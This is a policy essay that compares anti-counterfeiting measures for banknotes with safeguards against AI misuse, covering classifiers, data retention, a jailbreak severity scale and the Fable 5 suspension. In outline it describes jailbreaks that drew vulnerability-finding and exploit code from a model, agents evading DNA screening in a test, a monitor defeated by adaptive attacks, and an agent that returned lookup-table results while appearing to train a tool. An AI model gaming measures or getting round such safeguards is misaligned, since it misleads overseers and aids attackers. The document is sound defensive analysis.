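Colour copiers made amateur forgery easy, so central banks arranged for copiers to block the copying of banknotes. *The EURion Constellation* (Kuhn, 2002) described how a copier recognises a note by detecting five circles, each about a millimetre across and usually yellow, in a fixed arrangement. Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, found the pattern on the €10 note while experimenting with a colour copier that blocked banknotes. He named it after the constellation Orion and the currency code EUR.

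Issuers had been adding the circles to banknotes since about 1996 without announcing it. On one British £20 note they were the heads of musical notes, and on several US bills they are the zeros in small yellow numbers. The $1 and $2 bills don't have them.

Home computers got a separate system, the Counterfeit Deterrence System, which stops computers and imaging tools from capturing or reproducing the image of a protected note. The governors of the G10 central banks authorised its development in May 2000, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004). The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), then 27 central banks and note printers, developed it. The group's page *About CBCDG* now lists 36 members. Manufacturers adopt the system voluntarily, though the group's *Frequently Asked Questions*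 says that some countries are considering legislation or import restrictions.

Outsiders learned how the software behaves by testing it. Murdoch (2004), in *Software Detection of Currency*, gave it altered pictures of notes and found that it does not rely on Kuhn's circles. The software accepted a picture that contained all the circles and blocked another in which he had blanked them out. In a talk that year, Murdoch listed Photoshop, Paint Shop Pro, HP's printer drivers and Canon's scanner software among the products that carried the code. Digimarc, a watermarking company, had written it for the central banks, and even Adobe, which makes Photoshop, did not see the source code.

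Murdoch also noticed that the software classified ordinary pictures and unaltered banknotes quickly but took a few seconds longer on borderline cases. He inferred that it runs a series of tests, keeps a running score and stops as soon as the score is clearly high or low. Some AI developers now arrange their classifiers in much the same way to save computing. The delay illustrates why McKenzie and colleagues want every refusal by an AI system to take the same time.

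The designers had set the threshold to avoid false positives. Murdoch could not make the software flag a harmless picture, while other people reported that it was easy to get an image of a real note past it. Adobe said it had rejected earlier versions because they flagged too many legitimate images. A software company loses customers when its product blocks ordinary work, but someone else bears the loss when it misses a forgery.

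Even a perfectly accurate detector would have blocked some legitimate work, because a picture of a banknote does not show whether the user has permission to reproduce it. The Register's *Adobe anti-counterfeiting code trips up kosher users* (2004) quotes Jason Sheldon, a graphic designer who had the Bank of England's written permission to reproduce notes but could not do so in Photoshop. Central banks offered to supply approved images for such cases, which was a small-scale form of trusted access.

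The central banks wanted as little publicity as possible. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reports that they had asked Adobe not to publicise the code. But when the code blocked a picture, the user saw an error message with a link to a website on the rules for reproducing currency. Anthropic's hidden safeguard in Fable 5, by contrast, gave users no notice when it acted.

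Nobody can count the forgeries that copy-blocking has prevented. The National Research Council judged in an earlier report for the same US bureau that simple copy protection may deter an opportunist but not a determined criminal, who can find ways around it online. The council reached the same conclusion in its later study and warned that a badly made blocker could interfere with the equipment's normal operation.

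Such controls are still useful against amateurs. A teenager who tries to scan a banknote on impulse may give up when the scanner blocks the image, even though the detector runs on his own computer, where a skilled person could study it at leisure. AI refusals presumably deter some casual misusers in the same way.

The central banks' main advantage over AI developers is coordination. When several popular programs carry the same detector, an amateur blocked by one gains less by switching to another. AI companies guard their models separately, so an attacker can choose the least protected one. The companies could all use one shared classifier, but then one way around it would work on every model.

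### Marks that identify the printer

Copy-blocking keeps no record of who tried to copy a note, but other marks help police find a forger. Many colour laser printers cover each page with faint yellow dots, about a tenth of a millimetre wide, that encode the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. The pattern repeats across the page, so a fragment of the page can be enough to read it.

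Xerox and Canon developed the dots in the mid-1980s, when people feared that colour copiers would be used to make counterfeit money. The public first heard of them in 2004, when Dutch authorities used them to track counterfeiters. A year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, asked people to send in sample pages and decoded one of the patterns. TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018) describes a larger study of 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers. The study found previously unknown patterns, and the researchers released software that reads the dots and a tool that anonymises pages.

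The dots identify anyone who prints a page, including people with no link to counterfeiting. Security experts have suggested that the dots helped to expose a whistleblower who leaked secret US intelligence documents in 2017. Legislators did not decide on this trade-off. Schneier, in *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques*, quotes a 2014 paper by Embar, McHough and Wesselman, which found that no law required printer companies to track users this way.

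An AI developer's nearest equivalent to the dots is a log that links each conversation to an account. The log is much more intrusive because it records everything the person wrote, while the dots record only when and on which machine a page was printed. The log also stays with the developer, whereas the dots are on the page itself. If police find dangerous instructions on a suspect's computer, the text may not show which model wrote it, and they would have to ask each company to search its records.

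### Tracing notes to their makers

The Secret Service can often link counterfeit notes even when they carry no deliberate mark. It examines each counterfeit it receives for signs of how it was made, assigns it to a group and enters it in a database that helps police and banks around the world identify others. Notes from one press fall into the same group even if they turn up in different cities. Detectives can then look for whoever printed the notes instead of questioning everyone who spent one, many of whom did not know it was fake.

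In 2005 the Secret Service told a National Research Council committee that its conviction rate for counterfeiters was above 90%. The committee thought publicising this might discourage young opportunists. But a conviction rate normally covers only people who have been charged. If police charge one forger in ten and courts convict 90% of those, a forger's overall chance of conviction is 9%.

Figures on seizures are also hard to interpret. The committee praised the Secret Service for seizing about $100 million in counterfeits in 2004, when less than $15 million a year was passed. But its table for fiscal 2005 shows $35 million seized and $61 million passed in the United States and abroad combined.

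Amateur counterfeiters are harder to catch than professionals with large stockpiles. *Security Printing and Seals* points out that there are many of them, they are less likely to have criminal records, and each produces so little that the authorities take a long time to notice. Misuse of AI may follow the same pattern, with a few large operations that investigators can reconstruct and many individuals who each send a handful of requests.

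Developers can group suspicious conversations by wording or purpose, as Brown and colleagues' monitor does. If companies shared descriptions of these groups, they could recognise an attacker who moved from one model to another, much as a bank can recognise a note from a press that police have already identified. Finding a jailbreak's author achieves less than finding a forger, because closing a press stops it making notes, while other people can keep using a jailbreak after the company has banned its author.

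### Thirty days of conversations

This tracing is impossible if the developer deletes each conversation immediately, so Anthropic began to require 30 days of data retention with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. It planned to make such jailbreaks very expensive, and to monitor for any that succeeded and shut them down. It acknowledged that the retention rule carried "real costs" with customers.

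Retention also lets the company connect misuse spread over several sessions and accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that some attackers steal a company's login details, and the theft may show up only as a change from the account's normal behaviour.

Keeping conversations for thirty days is long enough to catch a fast attack but not a slow one. If someone spreads 60 requests evenly over 120 days, the developer never holds more than about 15 of them at once. The limit matters even more for tracing a crime that comes to light months later. A counterfeit note found after five years still carries evidence of how it was printed, but the conversation will be gone unless an investigation had already begun or the law required the developer to keep it.

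Many businesses thought even 30 days was too long. Banks, hospitals and law firms have their own duties of confidentiality, and some could not use a model whose developer stored their data. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic dropped the rule less than three months after introducing it. OpenAI had announced its own alternative, Private Safety Processing, a month earlier. It monitors for misuse without retaining customers' prompts and outputs.

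The headline overstates the change, because 30-day retention is still the default and exemptions last only until a new monitoring system is ready. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company can also withdraw an exemption, and its real-time classifiers still check all traffic from exempt customers.

Anthropic designed the new system with more than 100 customers. A company can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends any warning directly to the customer. The customer's staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations.

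Letting an organisation review its own warnings is sensible for a bank whose password has been stolen, because the bank is the victim and wants to stop the thief. It also works when an honest employer has a dishonest employee. But if the organisation itself is misusing the model, the warning goes to the suspect. Developers therefore need to choose carefully which organisations may review their own warnings, and to keep some power to act without them.

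### Bans, police and borders

A developer that confirms misuse can close the account. It can also refer the case to the police, who, unlike a company, can search a house or arrest the user. A ban alone is a mild penalty for someone who can open another account. For the same reason, the number of accounts a company bans is a better measure of its activity than of its success, since many of those accounts could belong to the same person.

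Borders weaken enforcement in both fields. In fiscal 2005, counterfeits printed on offset presses abroad made up $21.2 million of the $56.2 million passed in the United States. But police seized another $12 million of these notes abroad, which suggests that the Secret Service's work with foreign governments was effective, though such cooperation fails when the foreign government is itself the forger.

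Someone who misuses an AI model can be harder for the authorities to reach than a forger. Somebody has to take forged notes to the country where people will accept them and hand each one over in person, but a person misusing a model can send prompts from another country, under a false name or through a stolen account.

Suppose police identify one such user in a hundred, bring a tenth of those to trial, and win 90% of the cases. The chance of conviction is then 0.09%, a hundredth of the forger's 9% in the earlier example. The sentence would have to be a hundred times as heavy to keep the expected punishment the same, which is impossible for any serious crime. Penalties may still deter people with a career and a fixed address, such as scientists or employees of a large company. For anonymous users abroad, the developer has to rely mostly on making misuse difficult.

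### Rewards for reporting

People who hand in a counterfeit note lose its value, so many would rather destroy it or keep it as a souvenir. The National Research Council considered paying people to hand in counterfeits, but the main objection was that forgers could exchange their own fakes for real money. Its committee suggested a reward that the government would pay only if the counterfeiter was convicted, which would give forgers no reason to hand in their own work.

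AI developers can be more generous, because they want to buy jailbreaks from the people who make them. A jailbreak shows the developer exactly what needs repair, whoever found it. Anthropic has opened a programme for researchers to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks for Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of security flaws. It also published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had explored with the National Cyber Security Centre how far the disclosure methods used for software flaws would suit AI safeguards.

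In the flow model, such a programme reduces the stockpile of jailbreaks that people have found but not yet used for harm. It is less reliable than a seizure because the finder can keep a copy or sell the jailbreak again. The reward also has to compete with what a criminal would pay, and it does not attract someone who wants to use the jailbreak himself.

### DNA orders as a later checkpoint

Restricting materials is the US government's oldest defence against counterfeiting. The government began in the 1860s by relying on intaglio printing, which few people had the means to do. Today the paper and some of the inks are exclusive to the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, so a forger with a perfect digital image still has to find something convincing to print it on. The internet has weakened this control by making surplus presses and specialised materials easier to find.

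Biology has a similar checkpoint. An attacker who designs a dangerous genetic sequence still has to turn it into physical DNA, which laboratories commonly order from specialist companies. A supplier can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) places this screening between AI-assisted design and the synthesis of the DNA. The screening comes after the classifier, so a prompt that gets past the classifier does not by itself get an order past the supplier's checks. The customer also has to give a delivery address, which makes it harder to stay anonymous.

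How well DNA synthesis screening works is uncertain. Like a classifier, it has to recognise harm, whereas a banknote check can compare a note with a genuine design. A list of known dangerous sequences can also miss a new one that has the same function. In a test of language-model agents on three laboratory-related tasks, one of which involved evading DNA synthesis screening, every agent did better than the median human expert on all three. This doesn't show how often a real supplier would miss a dangerous order, but it suggests that the classifier and the screening are not independent checks, because someone who gets past a model's classifier may also get the model's help in evading the screening.

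If the two checks each missed 10% of attempts independently, 1% of attempts would pass both. If help from the model raised the screen's miss rate to 50%, that share would rise to 5%. An attacker can also look for a supplier that does not screen. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, reported the first serious bipartisan US legislation to make screening mandatory, but such a law would not bind every supplier abroad.

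### Rebuilding a restricted tool

Specialised AI tools for biology are another possible point of control. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* recommends restricting access in tiers according to each tool's risk while keeping it fair for legitimate researchers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 such tools in 76 countries, so there are many to cover.

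Access controls also assume that people cannot easily build the tool themselves. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, could help people build or modify harmful tools. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published a test of this in *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026). The team gave four agents the training data for a tool and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing it. Each agent had 12 hours, one graphics processor and no internet access. The team then scored the rebuilt tool as a percentage of the original's performance on one main measure.

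Only one of the three tools, a program that designs molecules, was closed to the public. The other two were ProteinMPNN, which proposes a protein sequence to fit a given shape, and RFdiffusion3, a more complex tool that generates protein structures. The team tested RFdiffusion3 on one basic function.

| Tool | Publicly available | Best valid result | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular design tool | No | 101.8% | $12.73 |
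| ProteinMPNN | Yes | 112.5% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3 | Yes | No clear reproduction | $31.24 |

All four agents roughly matched the closed tool, even with only the abstract. But the measure was the share of molecules that were chemically valid, which does not show whether any would be useful. Scores above 100% likewise mean that the agent concentrated on the measure rather than building a better tool. On RFdiffusion3, GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to succeed, but it had returned known protein structures from a lookup table instead of training a model. Claude Opus 5's best attempt reached 60%, but its structures were much less varied than the original's.

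Some agents may have remembered the published tools from training. An automated review found signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts on ProteinMPNN, but only 3 of 24 on the closed tool. Giving agents the full paper raised the average score on ProteinMPNN from 84.5% to 92.2%, so withholding the details would have made only a modest difference.

The team also tried to test Claude Fable 5, which refused the task. A safeguard on a general model can therefore help protect another organisation's specialised tool. This protection is limited because two of the agents that accepted the task were open-weight models, which people can run without the developer's supervision.

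Keeping a tool's code secret while publishing a paper about it is like locking up a press but releasing the drawings. The developer can still control the data, as an issuer controls its paper, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues recommend more work on such controls. Their test could not show how much these would help, because they supplied the data. For the closed tool, they lacked the original selection of compounds, but about a million ordinary drug-like molecules worked well enough instead. Restricting data is more promising where substitutes are scarce, as they may be for data from experiments on dangerous viruses.

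## Replacing a broken check

Controls on presses and data slow forgers down, but some still learn to copy each security feature. The issuer then has to replace the note. This takes years and costs money for everyone who owns a machine that accepts cash, and the old notes stay in circulation. A developer can retrain a safety classifier in weeks, but can't recall the less protected models that people already use.

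### The American redesign cycle

In March 1996 the Federal Reserve issued a new $100 note, thirteen years after the government started commissioning studies of the threat from colour copiers. According to *The issuance of series-1996 $100 Federal Reserve notes*, this was the first major change to the design of US currency in 66 years. Meanwhile, counterfeits made on office copiers rose from $1 million in 1990 to $2 million in 1991 and $6–8 million in 1992, according to the National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993). Forgers had hardly used inkjet printers before October 1992, but the Secret Service recorded 205 apparently unrelated cases over the next nine months.

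The Federal Reserve Board's *U.S. Treasury and Federal Reserve Announce Plans for Redesigned Notes* describes a strategy of improving the notes every seven to ten years, but the actual intervals have varied much more. The dates below come from Coin World's *OIG report on BEP includes update on redesign schedule* and the Bureau of Engraving and Printing's *Currency Redesign*.

| Note | First redesign | Second redesign | Planned third | Years between first and second | Years between second and third |
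|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 2000 | 2008 | 2032 | 8 | 24 |
| $10 | 2000 | 2006 | 2026 | 6 | 20 |
| $20 | 1998 | 2003 | 2030 | 5 | 27 |
| $50 | 1997 | 2004 | 2028 | 7 | 24 |
| $100 | 1996 | 2013 | 2034 | 17 | 21 |

Even the planned dates may slip. The Bureau presents them as issue dates, but Coin World says they are the dates when the notes should be ready for production. It gives ranges that end in 2035 for the $5 note and 2038 for the $100. In March 2026 the US Treasury told a court in its *Defendant's Status Report* (2026) that the new $10 note was on schedule for production that year.

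The Bureau says new security features need more than a decade of research, followed by years of testing in the note itself. More than 10 million machines around the world handle US currency, and their makers need sample notes in advance so the machines will accept the new design. At an illustrative $30 per machine, updating them for each new note would cost owners $300 million, and five notes issued two years apart would cost them $1.5 billion.

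The first two redesigns did not reduce counterfeiting below its earlier level. The number of counterfeits passed per genuine note rose by about a third between 1990 and 2007, according to Quercioli and Smith's figures. Cheap scanners and printers spread over the same period, so the rate might have risen much further with the old designs.

### Canada's coloured notes and the crisis of 2004

Canada has replaced its notes about every 15 years. *The Canadian Journey* (Moxley, Meubus and Brown, 2007) reports that forgers did not copy the 1954 series heavily until it had been in use for 13 years. By 1973 there were over 950 counterfeits for every million genuine $50 notes, and shops remained wary of the $50 for many years. The multicoloured notes of the 1970s then cut the rate of passed counterfeits by 93% to 99%. They had a range of tints beneath the main colour, which forgers could not easily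 reproduce on an offset press. The colour photocopiers that arrived in the 1980s could reproduce these tints easily.

The Bank of Canada's next defence was a foil patch that changed from gold to green when tilted. It took 16 years and millions of dollars to develop, first appeared on the $50 note in December 1989, and protected the higher denominations for most of the 1990s. In 2001, shops between Windsor and Montreal began to receive counterfeit $100 notes with a copy of the patch. The authorities eventually found more than 60,000 of them. At the worst point, about one in ten Canadian retailers refused all $100 notes.

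By then the Bank was working on a new series, but it had lost time. Government budget cuts and talk of a cashless society had made it cautious about investing in notes. It had also planned to print on Luminus, a layer of plastic between two sheets of paper, but the supplier withdrew in December 1999. The new $10 note came out in January 2001 on cotton paper, with three shiny maple leaves improvised to replace the image planned for the plastic. This hurried replacement gave forgers an easier target, and in 2004 counterfeits of the $10 note reached 1,292 per million, more than twice the rate for the $20.

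In 2004 the Bank of Canada issued $20, $50 and $100 notes that were much harder to counterfeit, with a holographic stripe, a watermark and a colour-shifting thread, and it upgraded the two smaller notes over the next two years. It also trained retailers, worked with police and prosecutors, and had commercial banks remove old notes faster. The Bank's *Annual Report 2006* credits the new notes, police action against counterfeiting operations, stricter courts and better checking by shops for the fall in counterfeiting. These changes all happened at about the same time, so the figures cannot show how much each contributed.

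| Year | Counterfeits per million notes in Canada |
|---|---|
| Most of the 1990s | well below 100 |
| 2004 | almost 500 |
| 2005 | 326 |
| 2006 | 221 |
| 2016 | 9 |
| 2018 | 16 |
| 2020 | 8 |

Much of this recovery came before Canada began to issue polymer notes in 2011, though those notes often get the credit. *Counterfeit Quality and Verification in a Monetary Exchange* (Fung and Shao, 2011) reported in February 2011 that counterfeiting was already back to its level before 2000. Polymer then helped to push it far lower. When three-quarters of the notes in circulation were polymer, forgers had copied only 0.56 per million of the polymer notes, according to Central Banking's *Counterfeiting rate ‘extremely low’ for Canadian polymer notes*.

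Forgers have since caught up to some extent. Bank of Canada figures show 6,474 counterfeit polymer notes in 2016, or 37% of all counterfeits found in circulation, and 28,426 in 2019, or 84%. The total number of counterfeits in 2019 was still small compared with the 552,700 found in 2004.

### The problem of old notes

A new banknote design makes forgery harder only for people who copy that design. Between 2004 and 2006, nearly three-quarters of the counterfeits found in Canada imitated older series. In 2016, forgers passed 1,432 copies of a 1970s $100 note, more than the 1,071 copies of its 2004 successor. If a quarter of Canadian notes that year were still pre-polymer, a pre-polymer note was about five times as likely to be counterfeit as a polymer one.

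Green and Weber (1996), in *Will The New $100 Bill Decrease Counterfeiting?*, examined this problem when the United States introduced its new $100 note and let people keep using the old ones indefinitely. In their model, forgers may ignore the new note until the last old one is gone, but this isn't inevitable.

In the model, people meet at random and trade, and only government agents can tell a genuine old note from a counterfeit. When an agent meets someone with an old note, he takes it and gives a new one in exchange if the old one was genuine. A person who loses a counterfeit this way decides whether to make another. Eventually the agents have replaced every genuine old note, so any old note that a buyer offers must be counterfeit. A seller may knowingly accept it anyway, because waiting for a buyer with new money is costly. He does so if

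*k* × *u* > *S* × *c* × (1 + *n* / (*ρ* + *k*)).

Here *k* is the chance of finding something he wants to buy in a given period, *u* is what that purchase is worth to him, *S* is the chance of meeting an agent, and *c* is the cost of making another counterfeit. *n* is the chance that a seller meets a buyer with new money, and *ρ* is the interest rate. The left side is his expected gain from spending the counterfeit. The right side is his expected loss to the agents, increased by a factor that depends on how easily he could have found good money instead.

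Suppose that *k* and *n* are both 10%, the purchase is worth $10, another counterfeit costs $4, and the interest rate is 5%. Once agents reach more than 15% of people in each period, sellers refuse old notes and forgery dies out. Without new notes, and with a 4% chance of meeting a buyer with a counterfeit, forgers would keep replacing the counterfeits they lost until agents reached about 27%. The new note therefore makes enforcement more effective, but it cannot end forgery without enforcement.

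Green and Weber find three possible outcomes: forgery continues at its old level, people refuse old notes at once, or old notes gradually disappear and forgery stops when it no longer pays. In a simulation of the gradual outcome, forgers replaced every confiscated counterfeit until period 426 and then stopped. An issuer could therefore see no improvement for a long time even if its policy was going to succeed. The model assumes that the public cannot recognise counterfeits and that nobody forges the new note. Canada's experience with polymer notes shows that the second assumption does not hold for long.

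Britain kept the overlap short when it replaced the round pound coin. The Royal Mint estimated that about one round pound in thirty was counterfeit, roughly 800 times the recent rate for Bank of England notes. A twelve-sided coin made of two metals entered circulation on 28 March 2017, and the round pound stopped being legal tender on 15 October. Owners of vending machines, parking meters and lockers had to pay to adapt them, but after 15 October forgers could no longer count on shops to accept their remaining coins.

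The United States could not easily have cancelled its old notes the same way in 1996. Foreigners held more than half of its currency, and old $100 notes made up over a quarter of the real value of all the money in Russia. Green and Weber point out that cancelling them suddenly would have shrunk Russia's money supply by more than America's shrank at the start of the Great Depression.

### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

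Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the month before, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Testers, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

Amazon researchers then found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, Anthropic received an export-control directive on 12 June barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone.

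The directive cited national security but, according to Anthropic, gave no specific details. The company understood that officials believed someone had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. There is a reasonable case for acting quickly on that belief. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials heard of the bypass three days after release and could not yet know how much further it might go. A suspension gave them time to find out.

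Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities. It objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people on such grounds, and said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

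Anthropic's first statement described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The exploit code appeared only in the fuller account of 30 June. This detail gives the government's position some support, because Anthropic's own policy lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable's classifiers should block. But Anthropic tested eight less capable models and found that all of them could write the same demonstration.

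The company retrained its classifier, which now blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The safety margin was already large, and the change gave programmers more false positives during routine coding and debugging.

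The suspension resembles Canadian shops' decision to refuse every $100 note because they could not tell good notes from bad at the till. The government likewise had no agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one.

### A scale for jailbreaks

After Fable's return, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its levels run from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four properties and adds the scores to get a provisional level.

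| Property | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Widely available tools can do the same | Output at the level of an expert, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets and types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
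| Ease of weaponisation | How little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Months of specialist work, or a reporter who keeps it secret | Already public |

Adding the scores makes sense if the scale is roughly logarithmic, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities they represent. A jailbreak that does twice as much damage per target and works on twice as many targets does four times the total damage. If each level were five times as serious as the one below, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

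A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated 0 overall, however easy or widely known it is. For any other jailbreak, assessors can raise the provisional level, for example when no repair is likely soon, but they cannot lower it.

Assessors measure capability gain against the tools available at the time. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell, the software flaw discussed earlier, would have been severe in December 2021 but would now score 0.

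This rule is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to repair first, but a low rating is weak evidence that the public is safe. If a rival releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every well-guarded model are rated less severe, even though attackers now have more help than before.

The rating also depends on what the jailbreak has produced so far. According to Anthropic, the Amazon bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, so it would presumably rate 0. Officials might still worry that the same method would find something new if applied to harder code. The scale could reflect that risk only if the assessor tested the method on harder cases before scoring capability gain. Developers have an interest in the result, so someone else should check it.

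A jailbreak's discoverability score can change overnight. It is 0 while a trusted researcher keeps the jailbreak secret, but it rises to the maximum as soon as someone posts the jailbreak online. A developer that delays a repair because of a low rating may have to rush once the jailbreak is public.

Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and has asked for criticism. It covers only cybersecurity and does not bind governments or other developers. Anthropic has separately promised to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and to tell the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks.

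### Whether a fast repair lasts

Eighteen days passed between the directive and the lifting of the controls. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing allows more than ten years for a new security feature, about 200 times as long. Once a developer deploys a new classifier, it checks every request to the models it guards. No old classifiers remain in circulation, and no customers' machines need updating.

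How much of the time a system is exposed depends on how fast the defender is compared with the attacker. If attackers need *f* days to break each new version and the developer needs *r* days to repair it, the system is open to them for a share *r* / (*r* + *f*) of the time. Canada's 1954 series held up for about 13 years, and the coloured $50 note arrived some eight years after that, so the share was about 38%. With an 18-day repair and attackers who need 60 days, it would be 23%. With the same repair time and attackers who need only one day, it would be 95%.

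The second case is realistic for experts such as the UK AI Security Institute's staff, who broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours. Most attackers are slower, but they can copy a method once someone publishes it. A developer cannot start repairs until it knows about the attack, so an attacker who keeps the method quiet can use it for longer.

A repair would last longer if it also blocked attacks that the developer had not yet seen. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a defence could do this. They took one example of each jailbreak strategy, had a language model write many similar ones (a step they call proliferation), and trained an input classifier on the results. The success rate of new attacks of the same kinds fell by a factor of more than 240. For variants that differed more from the examples, it fell by a factor of more than 15.

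If half the attacks had succeeded at first, those factors would leave about 0.2% of the familiar attacks and 3.3% of the variants working. The repair generalises, but much better to close copies than to new versions of an idea. An attacker with 100 independent variants would still have a 97% chance that at least one worked. The test also used existing attacks, whereas a real attacker would study the repaired classifier and look for what it missed.

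Later research also supports caution. Feng and colleagues repaired seven classifiers in 2026 without retraining them, but they knew exactly which misleading feature to suppress. Sabolić and colleagues tested a grouping monitor that became nearly useless once they adapted their attacks to it.

Anthropic's figure of over 99% is for the specific technique that Amazon reported, and Anthropic has not published a figure for variants. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests, which suggests it covers more than the reported prompts. A better test would give people who had not seen the training examples a fixed amount of time to adapt the old technique, and would report their success rate and the number of harmless requests blocked.

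Frequent repairs can block more and more requests from honest users. If each repair wrongly blocked another 0.02% of requests, twenty repairs would add 0.4 percentage points, slightly more than the increase in refusals that Anthropic measured for its first practical classifier. A central bank can drop an obsolete feature when it designs the next note. Likewise, a developer has to revise the whole classifier from time to time, as Anthropic did for biology in August 2026, instead of only adding to the list of things it blocks.

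### Models that nobody can withdraw

Old classifiers don't stay in circulation once they are replaced, but older versions of the models they protect do. Of the eight models that reproduced the exploit demonstration, five were Anthropic's, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.8, two were OpenAI's, and one was Kimi K2.7. Someone who wanted that demonstration didn't need to jailbreak Fable 5, just as a forger doesn't need to copy a polymer note while shops still accept paper ones.

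If a developer's older models run only on servers it controls, it can announce a date and switch them off, much as Britain withdrew the round pound, or it can put the new classifier in front of them. Customers with products built on an old model then have to adapt their software, as owners of parking meters had to adapt their machines. The developer has less reason to take either step for abilities that competitors' models also offer.

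Nobody can do the same with an open-weight model. The developer can put a classifier on the copy it hosts, but other people can run their copies without one. In Green and Weber's model, old notes disappear because government agents keep receiving them. Downloaded weights never have to change hands again, and anyone who has them can make more copies for free. Even if the developer withholds its next model, the last one remains available.

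The protection a classifier gives a leading model ends when freely available models catch up. Suppose they match the leading model's hacking skills after ten months. If attackers take a month to break the classifier each time, and the developer takes a month to repair it, the classifier keeps those skills from attackers for about five of the ten months. Halving the repair time would add less than two months of protection.

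Old models do become less useful to attackers looking for software flaws. A $100 note from the 1970s still buys $100 worth of goods, but a model that can find only well-known flaws is of little use once people have patched them. Anthropic gives this as a reason to let Fable 5 find flaws that many other models can already find, since defenders can then fix them first. Defenders in biology have no equally quick remedy, because instructions for making a pathogen remain dangerous until people have a vaccine or treatment, no matter how old the model that wrote them is.
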